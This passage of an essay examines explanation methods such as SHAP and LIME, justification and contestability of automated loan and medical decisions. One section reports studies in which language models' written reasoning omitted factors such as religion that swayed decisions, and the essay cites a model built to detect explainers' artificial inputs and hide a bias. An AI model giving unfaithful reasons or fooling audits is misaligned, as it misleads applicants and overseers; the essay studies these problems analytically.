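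SHAP was more sensitive to how Patel recorded the data. He replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band before passing it to the same forest. With three bands of equal width, the predicted category changed for only 5.8% of people. For 94%, the category stayed the same but SHAP's figure for age moved further than in 95% of simple reruns. With ten bands that each held similar numbers of people, this happened for 45%. Patel points out that the movement had a cause, since the forest received different ages. Even so, a lender could check that a change in record-keeping barely affects its decisions and not notice that the change has altered its explanations.

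Patel also found, reassuringly, that the three most important features were typically the same before and after the change. A lender that reported only the main factors, without figures, would therefore have sent nearly all of these people the same letter either way.

An explanation is less reassuring if another method would have picked different factors. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a combination of five models on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, then ranked the features by their average importance under SHAP and under LIME. The two lists shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME ranked owning a home first, and SHAP ranked it eleventh. The direction of a feature's effect could also vary between applicants. Of the 100 applicants they explained, only 53 had the more common sign for income's SHAP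 value, so knowing that income counted against one applicant barely helps predict whether it counted against another. Some of this variation may be correct, because an income that is ample for a small loan can be too low for a large one.

Their results also show how an accurate attribution can mislead. A record of an earlier default ranked sixteenth out of 17 features. Pratama and Tseng explain that the data included a loan grade, which already reflects the applicant's credit history, so the record itself added little to the model's predictions. A letter based on SHAP would mention the grade and leave out the default, even though the default helped to produce the grade. An applicant whose default was recorded by mistake would not know what to correct.

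Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal according to one method and against it according to another. They then compared six methods. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. On images, though, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the parts of a picture in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. They also asked data scientists how they dealt with disagreements, and 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary habit, such as picking a favourite method, or that the data scientist did not know.

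These are old results from older models, but better software won't remove the disagreement. Under the changed loan rule, LIME gives −4 and −2, SHAP gives −3.5 and −1.5, and each pair of figures is correct by its method's own definition. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, argue that explanations are almost never unique, and that an explanation short enough to understand has to leave something out. They attribute the differences between methods to different assumptions about what an explanation is. Agreement between two methods is also weak evidence that either is faithful, since both may rest on the same unsuitable reference cases.

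A lender that can choose among correct explanations can pick the one that suits it. It could even design a model that makes the explanation methods produce misleading results. Patel cites Slack and colleagues, who built a biased model for which LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations. This works because both methods test the model on artificial files, many of which don't resemble any real person's. A dishonest lender could use birthplace to score real applicants and ignore it whenever a file looks artificial. An auditor should therefore test the model on her own realistic files and not rely on the lender's explanations.

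### Rationalisations or idealisations?

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that LIME and SHAP have a more basic problem than noise and disagreement, because they offer only rationalisations. Babic and Cohen had already called such explanations "fool's gold" in 2023. In the 2026 paper, the three imagine a black box refusing Steve a loan. LIME then builds a simple model that would also have refused him, and the lender presents that model's weights as the explanation. On their view, an explanation should give the motivating reason, the one that actually led to the decision. The simple model played no part in the decision, so its weights are closer to an excuse thought of later.

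They support this by comparing him with Stacey, another applicant, for whom LIME would produce different weights because it fits a separate linear approximation around each applicant. This part of the argument is not convincing on its own. Under the changed loan rule, a missed payment affects the decision for someone who earns €30,000 but not for someone who earns €40,000, so a faithful explanation should differ between them.

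More seriously, a simple model can reach the right result for the wrong reason, as the broker's river rule did. LIME provides some protection, because its simple model has to match the black box for similar files as well as for the applicant's own, but how much depends on the fit. An R² of 0.545 leaves much of the black box's behaviour near the person unexplained.

The objection is weaker against counterfactuals. "With no missed payment, you would have got the loan" describes what the lender's own model would have done, not a stand-in. But such an explanation would not entirely satisfy Babic and colleagues, since a network could reach both the refusal and the approval by a process that nobody understands.

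The philosopher Will Fleisher has a reply that also covers LIME and SHAP. He compares them to idealised scientific models, which misrepresent their subject but can still provide real understanding of it. Páez's engineer, who uses Newton's physics to investigate a collapsed bridge, relies on such a model. If its false assumptions do not prevent her from understanding the collapse, LIME's simple model is not useless merely because it works differently from the black box.

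Fleisher is right that a difference in mechanism alone does not make an explanation bad. Zerilli reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer. One can predict its moves fairly well without knowing anything about its code by treating it as a player who wants to win.

Physicists know from testing that Newton's theory works for bridges but fails for objects moving at close to the speed of light. An explanation of an automated decision deserves the same trust only if somebody has tested it in the range where people will use it. Boge and Mosig (2025) defend a similar condition for science in *Put it to the Test*. They think the outputs of explanation methods can lead to genuine understanding when researchers make them testable and use them as part of a wider investigation.

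The reply works for the applicant if its falsehoods don't affect what she needs to know. Suppose the lender uses the changed rule and LIME's figures of −4 and −2. These don't match the model exactly, because the simple model would give her a score of about 2.3 instead of 2. The mismatch does her no harm if the lender tells her only that her income and the missed payment both counted against her, and that she would have passed without the missed payment. The lender can confirm the last claim by rerunning its model. SHAP's figure of −1.5 is correct, but it is harmful if the lender presents it as the number of points she would regain. The reply also fails if the simple model leaves out the feature in dispute. If an applicant suspects that her birthplace counted against her, an explanation that omits birthplace for brevity is useless to her, however well it fits the model.

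Scientists can keep testing an idealised model for decades, and others can repeat the tests, but a loan applicant receives one letter and usually has no access to the lender's model. So the lender has to test the explanation for her, or let someone independent do it, and the letter should include only explanations that have passed.

### When a language model explains its own decision

Some lenders and employers may prefer to ask a language model for a decision and the reasons for it. The explanation then comes from the system that made the decision, but the model produces it in the same way as any other text, by generating words that are likely to follow the text so far. It has learned from many documents in which people give reasons for refusing loans, so it can write a sensible reason whether or not that reason affected its decision. Training can reward explanations that readers find convincing,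 but nobody has a record of the true reasons to compare them with.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This may help explain the answer, because the answer can depend on the written steps. But something in the application may influence both the steps and the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested for this in seven language models that decided on loans, job interviews and university places. They compared decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion, and checked whether the model's written reasoning gave that difference as a reason. Across 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority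 religions. When changing the religion reversed the decision, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one pair, the model treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one application and as outweighed by the applicant's strengths in the other.

Each response gave a relevant reason and correct figures, so a reader can see the fault only by comparing the two decisions.

Another language model wrote the variations used in the experiment, and it sometimes changed more than it should have. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore discarded 42% of the differences they had planned to test, and some flawed ones may have remained. The models tested date from 2025, and even these differed a good deal from one another. Grok 4.1 Fast commented on applicants' backgrounds far more often than the others, although sometimes only to call them irrelevant. The result therefore can't show how often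 today's models leave out a reason, but it does show that a lender can't rule out hidden influences even by reading the reasoning carefully.

When a model explains its decision with a counterfactual, one can check the answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to classify a text, make the smallest edit that would change their own classification, and then classify the edited version. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. When the models had to name the key evidence before editing, their edits came closer to what people considered important but changed the classification less often. So instructions that make an explanation look more reasonable can also make it less faithful.

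*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that models could easily produce counterfactuals that were true but trivial, and that making the changes smaller tended to make the counterfactuals false. Telling the models to predict their own responses did not help much. In the loan example, "You would have got the loan with an income of €200,000" is true, but the change is too large to be of use to the refused applicant. An income of €31,000 would be a more useful target, but it raises her score only to 2.2, which is too low for approval.

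Such accounts can still be useful. In experiments, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped people predict how the models would respond to altered questions. However, an account can be a fair guide to a model's usual behaviour and still omit the factor that decided a particular case. It makes sense to treat the account as a hypothesis, which the lender can test by changing the entry the model mentions and asking for a new decision.

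A lender might instead keep its ordinary scoring model and use a language model only to turn SHAP or LIME figures into a letter. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a small language model. In the case they examined, the applicant had asked to borrow $92,000, a full year's income, and the scoring model put the risk of default at 94%. The language model wrote that the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing had raised the risk, but according to the figures, all three had lowered it. It also left out the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. Pratama and Tseng suspect that its explanation reflected common beliefs about lending, for example that loans for new ventures are risky.

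This was one letter from a weak model, so it doesn't show how often stronger models make such mistakes. But Pratama and Tseng propose a remedy that takes little computation and can be used with any model. A program checks that the letter cites only the supplied factors, gives each the right direction and includes the largest. If the letter fails, the lender sends a standard form. These checks compare the letter only with the attributions, so a letter could pass them all and still wrongly state that correcting the applicant's record would leave her below 4 points. To catch that error, the lender has to rescore her file without the missed payment.

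## What makes a decision justified, and can it be justified without being explained?

Suppose the lender's letter correctly traces the refusal to the missed payment recorded in the applicant's file. There was still no good reason to refuse her, because she had in fact paid every bill. So a correct explanation can leave a decision unjustified. It is more controversial whether a decision can be justified when nobody can explain it, but several writers think it can.

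### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anybody. Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood so that the transfusion service will test him for it. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he knew his doctor could have tested him just as well without putting other patients at risk.

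A scoring model has no beliefs or desires, so it has motivating reasons only in the loose sense that certain entries and calculations produced its score. In the loan case, the motivating reason was the entry "missed payments: 1". The lender thought it had a normative reason as well, because a missed payment would have been some evidence that the applicant might not repay, but she had not missed one.

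It is less clear whether the lender did anything wrong when it first refused her. Babic and colleagues cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who holds that normative reasons are objective and do not depend on what the person acting has in mind. On his view, the lender never had this reason to refuse her. Someone might reply that a lender can only go by its evidence, so the refusal was reasonable as long as nothing cast doubt on the record. But once she produces her receipts, neither the facts nor the evidence support the refusal, so the lender must reconsider on either view. If 99% of its records are correct, the lender has a good reason to believe an undisputed record, but only a weak reason to ignore a receipt.

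### The decision, the rule and the system

The applicant can ask the lender to justify this refusal, the rule behind it, or the decision to use an automated system. The billing error caused a sensible rule to produce an unjustified refusal. A bad rule can also produce a refusal that another rule would justify. For example, a lender that refused everyone born abroad would turn away some people who could not have repaid any loan.

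It may be wrong to use even an accurate prediction from a sound model. Babic and colleagues discuss a model that estimates when a patient will die, loosely based on a Stanford system that predicts deaths over the next 3 to 12 months from health records. A hospital that could explain such a prediction perfectly would still have to decide whether to tell the patient, since the news could disrupt the rest of their life.

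Each of these justifications can fail in its own way:

| What the lender has to justify | A reason in its favour | What would defeat that reason |
|---|---|---|
| This refusal | The applicant scored below 4 | A false entry in her file, or a different standard for other people |
| The rule | The weights predict who repays, and the threshold reflects a reasonable attitude to risk | Evidence that the weights predict badly or treat some group unfairly |
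| Using the system at all | It makes fewer serious mistakes than loan officers would | A better alternative, or a good reason not to automate such decisions |

### Trust without understanding

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They begin with paracetamol, which doctors have recommended for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain. People trust such medicines because they believe that the agencies that approve them care about safety, and because companies have to test them in large trials.

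Understanding does not guarantee trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Understanding this rule better would make people trust it less.

They conclude that decision subjects mainly need normative reasons. Their example is Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. They think LIME or SHAP would give him only a rationalisation. He needs to hear how he compares with other patients in his need for a kidney, his chances of a successful transplant and the years of good health he would gain. The hospital may also have principles that it will not give up for better results, such as never counting race or religion.

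Their other model is the appeal court. In many American federal appeals, the judge accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors. She may suspect that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor, but she reviews the reasons he gave, not his motives. Similarly, if a judge has to decide whether "navigable waters" includes wetlands, the quality of her arguments doesn't depend on whether she wants to protect wetlands.

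The comparison with medicine supports the claim that people can trust what they do not understand. But a drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not, whereas a lender has no repayment records for the people it refused. Its evidence of reliability is therefore weakest for the people to whom it owes a justification. A trial also has an agreed aim, such as relieving pain. No trial can show how to weigh a young patient's extra years of life against an older patient's greater need, which is why Babic and colleagues require a model to be justifiable as well as reliable.

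The red sports car example partly weakens Babic and colleagues' argument. People can stop trusting this rule only because they can read it. If a neural network had learned the same quirk, patients might go on trusting it when they should not. Babic and colleagues grant in a note that understanding an algorithm can be enough to make someone distrust it, which is a strong reason to want that understanding.

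The appeal court is a poor model for reviewing the refused applicant's case, because it usually takes the facts as settled. It can do so because both sides have already had a chance to dispute them at trial, whereas the applicant has had no such chance. A reviewer who took the lender's facts as settled would uphold the refusal, since the lender's reasons would be sound if she had missed a payment.

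### Process, outcome and the right to a justification

One large question Babic and colleagues leave open is whether to justify the process that led to a decision or the pattern of outcomes. They imagine a queue of 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and 50 black patients in their twenties, all in good health. The white patients fill the first 50 places, and Tom, who is black, is 57th. The outcome looks indefensible, but someone might defend it if a random procedure, such as tossing coins, had determined every place. Babic and colleagues think the answer depends on the setting. Chance may be a fair way to hand out scarce vaccines in an emergency, but it is normally a bad way to allocate kidneys.

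The coin-toss defence also has to be true. A random order would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so Tom should not believe the hospital unless it can show how it produced the queue. Anyone who justifies a decision on the grounds that the process was fair has to know something about that process.

The same need arises in their example of a flu outbreak. A hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first and later finds that it has refused black patients four times as often as white ones. Its policy may still be sound if the white patients were sicker, but may not be if its measure of sickness misses illness in black patients. Somebody has to find out which is true by explaining the difference in refusals, though not necessarily by tracing a model's calculations.

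It is also unclear when anyone owes a justification. Babic and colleagues see no need to justify every trade that an algorithm makes on a financial market. At the other extreme, people may have a right to a justification when a system allocates scarce medical care. For decisions in between, Babic and colleagues suggest giving a justification to those who apply for it. They value justifications because they open a decision-maker's reasons to criticism, give society a chance to stop and think, and show respect for the person refused. They also warn that justifications can serve merely to placate people.

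Giving reasons only on request would be risky in lending. The refused applicant does not know that her file contains an error, so she may see no point in asking. The lender could send everyone it refuses a short letter giving the reasons, at little cost.

Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate justification. A machine can learn what most people believe is right, but the majority may be wrong, and slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had supported it. Górski is more optimistic and thinks language models could in principle write justifications from the facts of a case and the output of explanation methods, with expert rules to prevent errors. These positions are closer than they look, because Górski wants a program to apply standards that people have chosen, and Babic and colleagues mainly object to letting a machine choose the standards.

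### What should the lender publish?

According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that justification and explanation differ in kind, and that a legitimate system must be justifiable and contestable as well as explainable. Henin has applied his research to the system that allocates donor hearts in France, where a patient may lose a great deal if a decision is made for a bad reason. Requiring contestability improves on requiring justification alone because it gives the person affected a chance to reject the reasons offered.

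*Explainability and Justification of Automatic-Decision Making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes justifications as reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable, which is different from getting people to accept it. A lender could write such a soothing letter that every refused applicant accepted the result, even if the refusals were wrong.

Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at an idea, and the context of justification, which is the case for accepting it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of the evidence. Górski thinks explanation methods belong to the context of discovery, while the reasoned account that a bank owes its customers belongs to the context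 of justification.

Górski compares a bank that buys credit scores with a court that hears an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but they cannot justify a judgment just by saying that the expert has decided. He also mentions the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families. The authorities relied on the results because the "computer said so", and an accurate trace of the computer's calculations would not have made that reason a justification.

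But discovery and justification are harder to separate in lending than in chemistry. Benzene has the same structure however Kekulé came to think of it, and other chemists can test his idea. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it judged her by the same standard as everyone else. Whether this is true depends on how the lender reached its decisions. If equal treatment is part of the justification, then part of the context of discovery belongs to the context of justification.

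Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, take this into account. They want those responsible for a system to publish four things:

- the goals and moral limits of the system, and why they are worth pursuing;
- how the developers translated these goals into quantities that a computer can work with;
- how well the system achieves them, and how the developers tested this;
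- proof that the system applies the same rules to everyone.

One example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The goal is safety without too much disruption. The developers might treat admitting a terrorist and turning away an innocent fan as equally bad, and train the system to make as few mistakes as possible. If they publish this choice, security experts can reasonably object that admitting a terrorist is far worse. If one spectator in 50,000 is a terrorist, a system that lets everyone in is right 99.998% of the time. Critics can see this problem without understanding how the system recognises faces.

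The same approach would work for the loan system. The lender might say that it wants to lend profitably without discriminating, that it counts a loan as a default after three months without payment, and that it has tested its predictions on borrowers from each region. An expert could question each of these choices but could not discover any of them by inspecting the model's weights.

Loi and colleagues also explain how a mistaken decision can be justified. Any system based on predictions will refuse some people who would have repaid, because the information needed to avoid such mistakes may not exist, may cost too much or may invade people's privacy. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that if institutions are just and officials apply them consistently, the resulting shares are just, whatever they are. On this view, an applicant cannot demand an exception merely because the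 prediction about her may be wrong. Making exceptions for everyone who asked would prevent the system from achieving its goals, and making one only for the director's son would fail to treat the others with equal respect. Loi and colleagues add that retraining a model changes the rules, so in important decisions the lender should announce the change and justify it by a considerable gain in performance.

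This is a good answer to an applicant whose true record makes her look riskier than she is, but it does not cover the billing error. The information that would have prevented this mistake existed and would have been easy to check. An applicant who complained about the error would not be asking for an exception, since everyone has the same interest in a correct file. Publishing a system's design helps to justify the rule and the use of the system, but to justify a single refusal, the lender also needs a way to find and correct false entries.

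### Good reasons for decisions made on bad ones

The claim that justification does not depend on explanation is hardest to defend when a good reason hides a bad one. Suppose the lender's model secretly subtracts a point from applicants born abroad. A woman born abroad earns €25,000 and has no missed payments and one credit line. By the published rule she scores 5 − 0 − 1 = 4, which is enough, but the model gives her 3 and the lender refuses her. The lender writes to her that her income leaves too small a margin for safety. This is a respectable reason, and a cautious lender might well have set the threshold at 5. Her neighbour, who was born locally and has an identical file, gets a loan and a letter in which the lender gives an equally respectable reason, that his risk is acceptable.

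A reviewer who read either letter by itself, as an appeal judge reads an opinion, would find nothing wrong, but the refusal is unjustified because of what led to it. Babic and colleagues concede in a note that it would matter to an appeal court if the trial judge had taken a bribe, but they treat this as an extreme exception. Neither a bribe nor a hidden penalty for foreigners changes the written reasons, so reading them more carefully would not reveal how often such things happen.

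Górski mentions a case that raises the same difficulty. American courts have accepted that the formula behind COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, may stay secret where the decision has a separate rationale. This is close to what Babic and colleagues recommend. But a rationale is separate only if the judge would have made the same decision without the score. If she chose the sentence because of a high score and then found other grounds for it, the defendant still has an interest in knowing what went into the score.

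Babic and colleagues could reply that the lender's refusal of the foreign-born woman was never justifiable, because a lender must treat similar people alike. That is correct, and it preserves their view that normative reasons are what ultimately matter. But the justification then depends on how the lender reached its decisions, and somebody has to be able to find that out.

### How far can auditing go?

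That person could expose the hidden penalty by comparing refusal rates or submitting paired applications, without knowing how the model works inside. This is the best reply Babic and colleagues can make, and it largely succeeds, because establishing this kind of discrimination requires knowing that birthplace changed the result, but not how the model's calculations produced the change.

An audit only tests for what the auditor thinks to check, however. Few auditors would check whether a hospital penalises people with red sports cars. Finding such a penalty by chance would also take a lot of data. Suppose one patient in a hundred drives such a car, and the penalty lowers those patients' chance of a kidney from 50% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, the auditor would need the records of about 78,000 patients. With access to the model,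 she could test for the penalty using a few pairs of test files, but only if she already suspected that cars mattered. Anyone who could read the rule would notice the penalty immediately.

Auditors also need a standard for judging what they find. Loi and colleagues point out that if postcodes stand in for race, no explanation of a single decision will mention race. Conversely, a lender may use race in a model to make its errors fairer. One definition of fairness requires that among people who would repay, the same proportion of each group gets a loan, and likewise among people who would not. A lender might have to treat two groups' scores differently to achieve this. An auditor who found that changing an applicant's race reversed a decision would then know that race had influenced it, but she could not tell whether that influence was unjust without knowing the lender's aims and whether they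 were legitimate. This is another reason to publish those aims.

Group figures help an individual applicant even less. The hidden penalty changes the outcome only for foreign-born applicants who would otherwise have scored at least 4 but less than 5. If 30 of 1,000 foreign-born applicants are in that range, an auditor may find that the penalty raised the group's refusal rate by three percentage points. That would justify changing the system, but no applicant could learn from it whether she was one of the 30. The lender would have to score her file again without the penalty to find out. *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (2025) therefore treats fairness as both a property of a system and an individual's right to obtain information about the decisions that affect her and use it to seek redress.

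Babic and colleagues are right that a lender can justify a refusal even if nobody understands its network's calculations. But the lender must know which facts the decision relied on, whether they are true and whether anything improper changed the result. Even a perfect audit for discrimination wouldn't establish all of this, because it would miss a billing error. Many people would call some of what the lender must know an explanation.

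### Do people ask more of machines than of judges?

If a human judge's motives are hidden too, it may seem unfair to demand so much of a machine. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspect critics of algorithms of a double standard. They review evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent, and argue that people expect too much of algorithms because they overestimate how much they can learn about human decision-makers. They therefore prefer explanations in terms of beliefs and aims, like those people give one another, to accounts of a tool's "architectural innards".

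A study described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reached a similar conclusion. It warned that society may lose out if people hold opaque but more accurate algorithms to higher standards than the humans they only think they understand. The magazine responds that "more accurate" is an important qualification, and that someone has to establish that accuracy separately for hiring, healthcare and punishment.

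Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reconstructs the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues as two premises, that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, it is a mistake to worry that such systems should be more transparent. The second premise is weaker, because if judges and algorithms are equally opaque, perhaps both should be more open. An employer who discovers that interviewers cannot say why they reject people has a reason to give them written criteria rather than buy software with the same fault.

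The first premise is partly true, but for a reason that makes it more reasonable to demand more of models. An auditor can give a model the same file a thousand times, changing one entry each time, whereas a judge would remember the case and guess what the auditor was testing. It makes sense to require a check where it is easy and reliable, even if no similar check exists for people.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. Scale may be another reason for a higher standard. Suppose five of a lender's 50 loan officers are prejudiced against foreigners. If the officers share the work equally, about one foreign applicant in ten will get a prejudiced officer, and the rest may get a fair hearing. If the lender replaces all 50 with a model that has learned the same prejudice, every foreign applicant will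 face it. The lender can repair the model more easily than it can reform five people, but only after somebody has found the fault.

The charge of a double standard is a good objection to demands that make decisions worse. If a lender replaced a network that wrongly refused 100 good borrowers a year with a readable model that wrongly refused 130, it would wrongly refuse thirty more people a year so that others could have clearer explanations. That may not be justified if the only gain is knowledge of the mechanism. But telling the applicant which entries the lender used does not make the model less accurate. Courts routinely expect judges to set out the facts behind their rulings, so an applicant who asks for those entries is holding the machine to the same standard as a judge.

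## What information does a person need to contest a decision?

The refused applicant wants to know which entries the lender used so that she can do something about the refusal. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on this interest. She begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the state arrests and executes without telling him the charge. He can't follow rules he doesn't know, and he can't show he has done nothing wrong. Vredenburgh says he lacks informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules and hold them to account for mistakes.

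On Vredenburgh's view, a demand on decision-makers is a right if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and is not too burdensome. She thinks the demand for explanations meets these conditions in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. One alternative would be to give people evidence of wrongdoing and let them work out how to use it. She argues against this with the case of Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom several employers turned down for low-skill jobs. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known what it meant. To challenge such a test, they need to know why the employer thinks it matters for the job.

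Vredenburgh thinks people are owed a general account of the rules and the reasons for them, along with free expert help, but usually not a detailed history of their own case. She cites an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners published the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing how the system handled their own files.

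That worked because the fault was in the method, and people knew when they had earned their money. The loan applicant's problem is a billing error in her file. The formula alone would only puzzle her, so she needs to see the entries in the file as well.

### Winning next time or overturning the refusal

A lender that tells a rejected applicant she would have been approved with an income of €40,000 is offering recourse, which means guidance on how to get a better decision in future. Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct. If she contests the refusal, she claims that the lender should have approved her on the existing facts. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) explains the difference in terms of repayment. Recourse should turn someone who would not repay into someone who would, which should also change the decision.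 A successful challenge changes only the decision, because the person would have repaid anyway.

Seeking recourse and challenging a decision require different information. Huang and Grote point out that recourse must concern things people can change, such as work experience, while a challenge often concerns things they can't, such as race or age. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both aims. If the applicant is told to earn €10,000 more, she could spend years trying to do so unnecessarily when correcting her file would get her the loan now.

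It may be poor advice even as recourse, because changing one entry can change another. Suppose she finds a better job but has to open a second credit line to buy a car for the commute. She would then score 8 − 3 − 2 = 3, and the lender would refuse her again.

### Four levels of contestability

Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decision-maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. A decision is normatively correct if it matches y. Since the bank cannot see the future, it settles for a rule about probabilities:

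approve if p(x) > τ

Here x is the applicant's true features, p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ is a threshold that reflects how much risk the bank accepts. A decision that follows this rule is epistemically correct, even if the borrower later loses her job and defaults. But the bank doesn't know p, and its files may contain mistakes, so it instead approves if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is its model's estimate of p and x̃ is the features recorded in the file.

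A person can therefore show four different things, from the strongest ground for complaint to the weakest:

| Level | What she shows | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision got the outcome wrong | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given her true features | People with her true record repay often enough to pass |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some similar file | It wrongly approves or refuses someone who earns slightly more |
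| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar file | It estimates 85% instead of 90%, which may not change any decision |

Only the top two levels concern her own refusal, so only they give the lender a reason to reverse it. If her file is accurate, an epistemically wrong decision about her implies both lower levels, because she is part of her own neighbourhood and a wrong decision requires a wrong probability. The lower levels do not imply that the decision about her was epistemically wrong. The top level does not imply the second either, since some applicants would have repaid even though people with their record repay too rarely to be approved.

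"Normative" has a narrow meaning here, because Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the bank's aims, such as the complaint that its threshold is too strict.

### Why explanations stop at the lower levels

Many researchers hope that explanations will expose mistakes by conflicting with common sense, but such a conflict may not show which decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues, for example, trained a decision tree on German credit records. It was right in 68% of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right in 70%. The tree rejected an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382, even though asking for more money should not help. The mistake could be rejecting the smaller request or approving the larger one, so the conflict does not show that the applicant deserved the loan.

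The general argument has the same form. Suppose two people are so alike that they should get the same decision, and a counterfactual shows that the model would treat them differently. Then the model is wrong about one of them, but we can't tell which from the counterfactual, so it establishes only somewhere contestability.

LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs near a case, reaches only the lowest level. Suppose everyone agrees that better finances never make repayment less likely, but LIME gives finances a negative weight. If everyone is right, the true probability fits LIME's falling line best by staying flat, so the average squared error between the true probability and LIME's sum is at least the variance of that feature's contribution to the sum. If LIME fits the model more closely than this, the model must give wrong probabilities somewhere near the case. But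 those probabilities might all be on the right side of the threshold, in which case the decisions would still be correct.

One of their counterexamples can be extended to show what this means for applicants. Imagine that a single measure of financial health, from 0 to 1, equals the true probability of repaying, and that the lender wants to approve everyone above 0.5. Its model gives estimates that rise to 1 at the midpoint and then fall back to 0:

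| Financial health | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse | Approve |

The applicants at 0.20 and 0.80 can both complain that the model would approve somebody almost identical to them, but only the one at 0.80 should have got the loan. LIME would produce the same suspicious negative weight for the applicants at 0.60 and 0.80, although the model's decision about the one at 0.60 was correct.

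Freiesleben and colleagues also consider anchors, which are sets of conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same decision. Suppose a model refuses 95% of nearby applicants who want a long loan and have little in their current account, but good savings are a sufficient reason for approval. If more than 5% of all nearby applicants meet those two conditions and also have good savings, the model must be refusing some people it should approve.

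This last result still leaves room to contest some decisions. Their counterexample concerns a person to whom the sufficient reason doesn't apply. If it does apply to a refused applicant, the refusal is wrong, and she can say so without an anchor. Similarly, if the lender insists that it was right to approve her near-twin, and agrees that the two should get the same decision, it has conceded that she should be approved. So she can sometimes use explanations and intuitions to overturn a decision, but only if she also knows which decisions are correct, which an explanation of the model does not tell her.

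### Two equally accurate models

One kind of evidence that can reach the epistemic level comes from training the model again. Suppose the lender's developers produce two models from the same data, and each approves scores of 4 or more:

A = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments − 1 × credit lines

B = 2 × income − 1 × missed payments − 2 × credit lines

Tested on 1,000 past borrowers, each model is right about 900. Both are wrong about the same 60 people, and each is wrong about another 40 whom the other gets right. These are their scores for applicants who earn €30,000:

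| File | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment, no credit lines | 3, refused | 5, approved |
| No missed payments, two credit lines | 4, approved | 2, refused |
| The refused applicant's file, with the billing error | 2, refused | 3, refused |
| Her corrected file | 5, approved | 4, approved |

The models disagree about 80 of the 1,000 borrowers, and each is right about half of them. The lender can truthfully say its model is 90% accurate overall, but for these 80 borrowers it does no better than a coin toss.

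Researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is so common. As long as a model makes errors, another model could in principle make the same number of errors about different people. Developers also make many choices about data and methods that could reasonably have been different.

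Freiesleben and colleagues argue that models from the same selection process have an equal claim to be right. They prove that if one picks such a model at random, then for any given person

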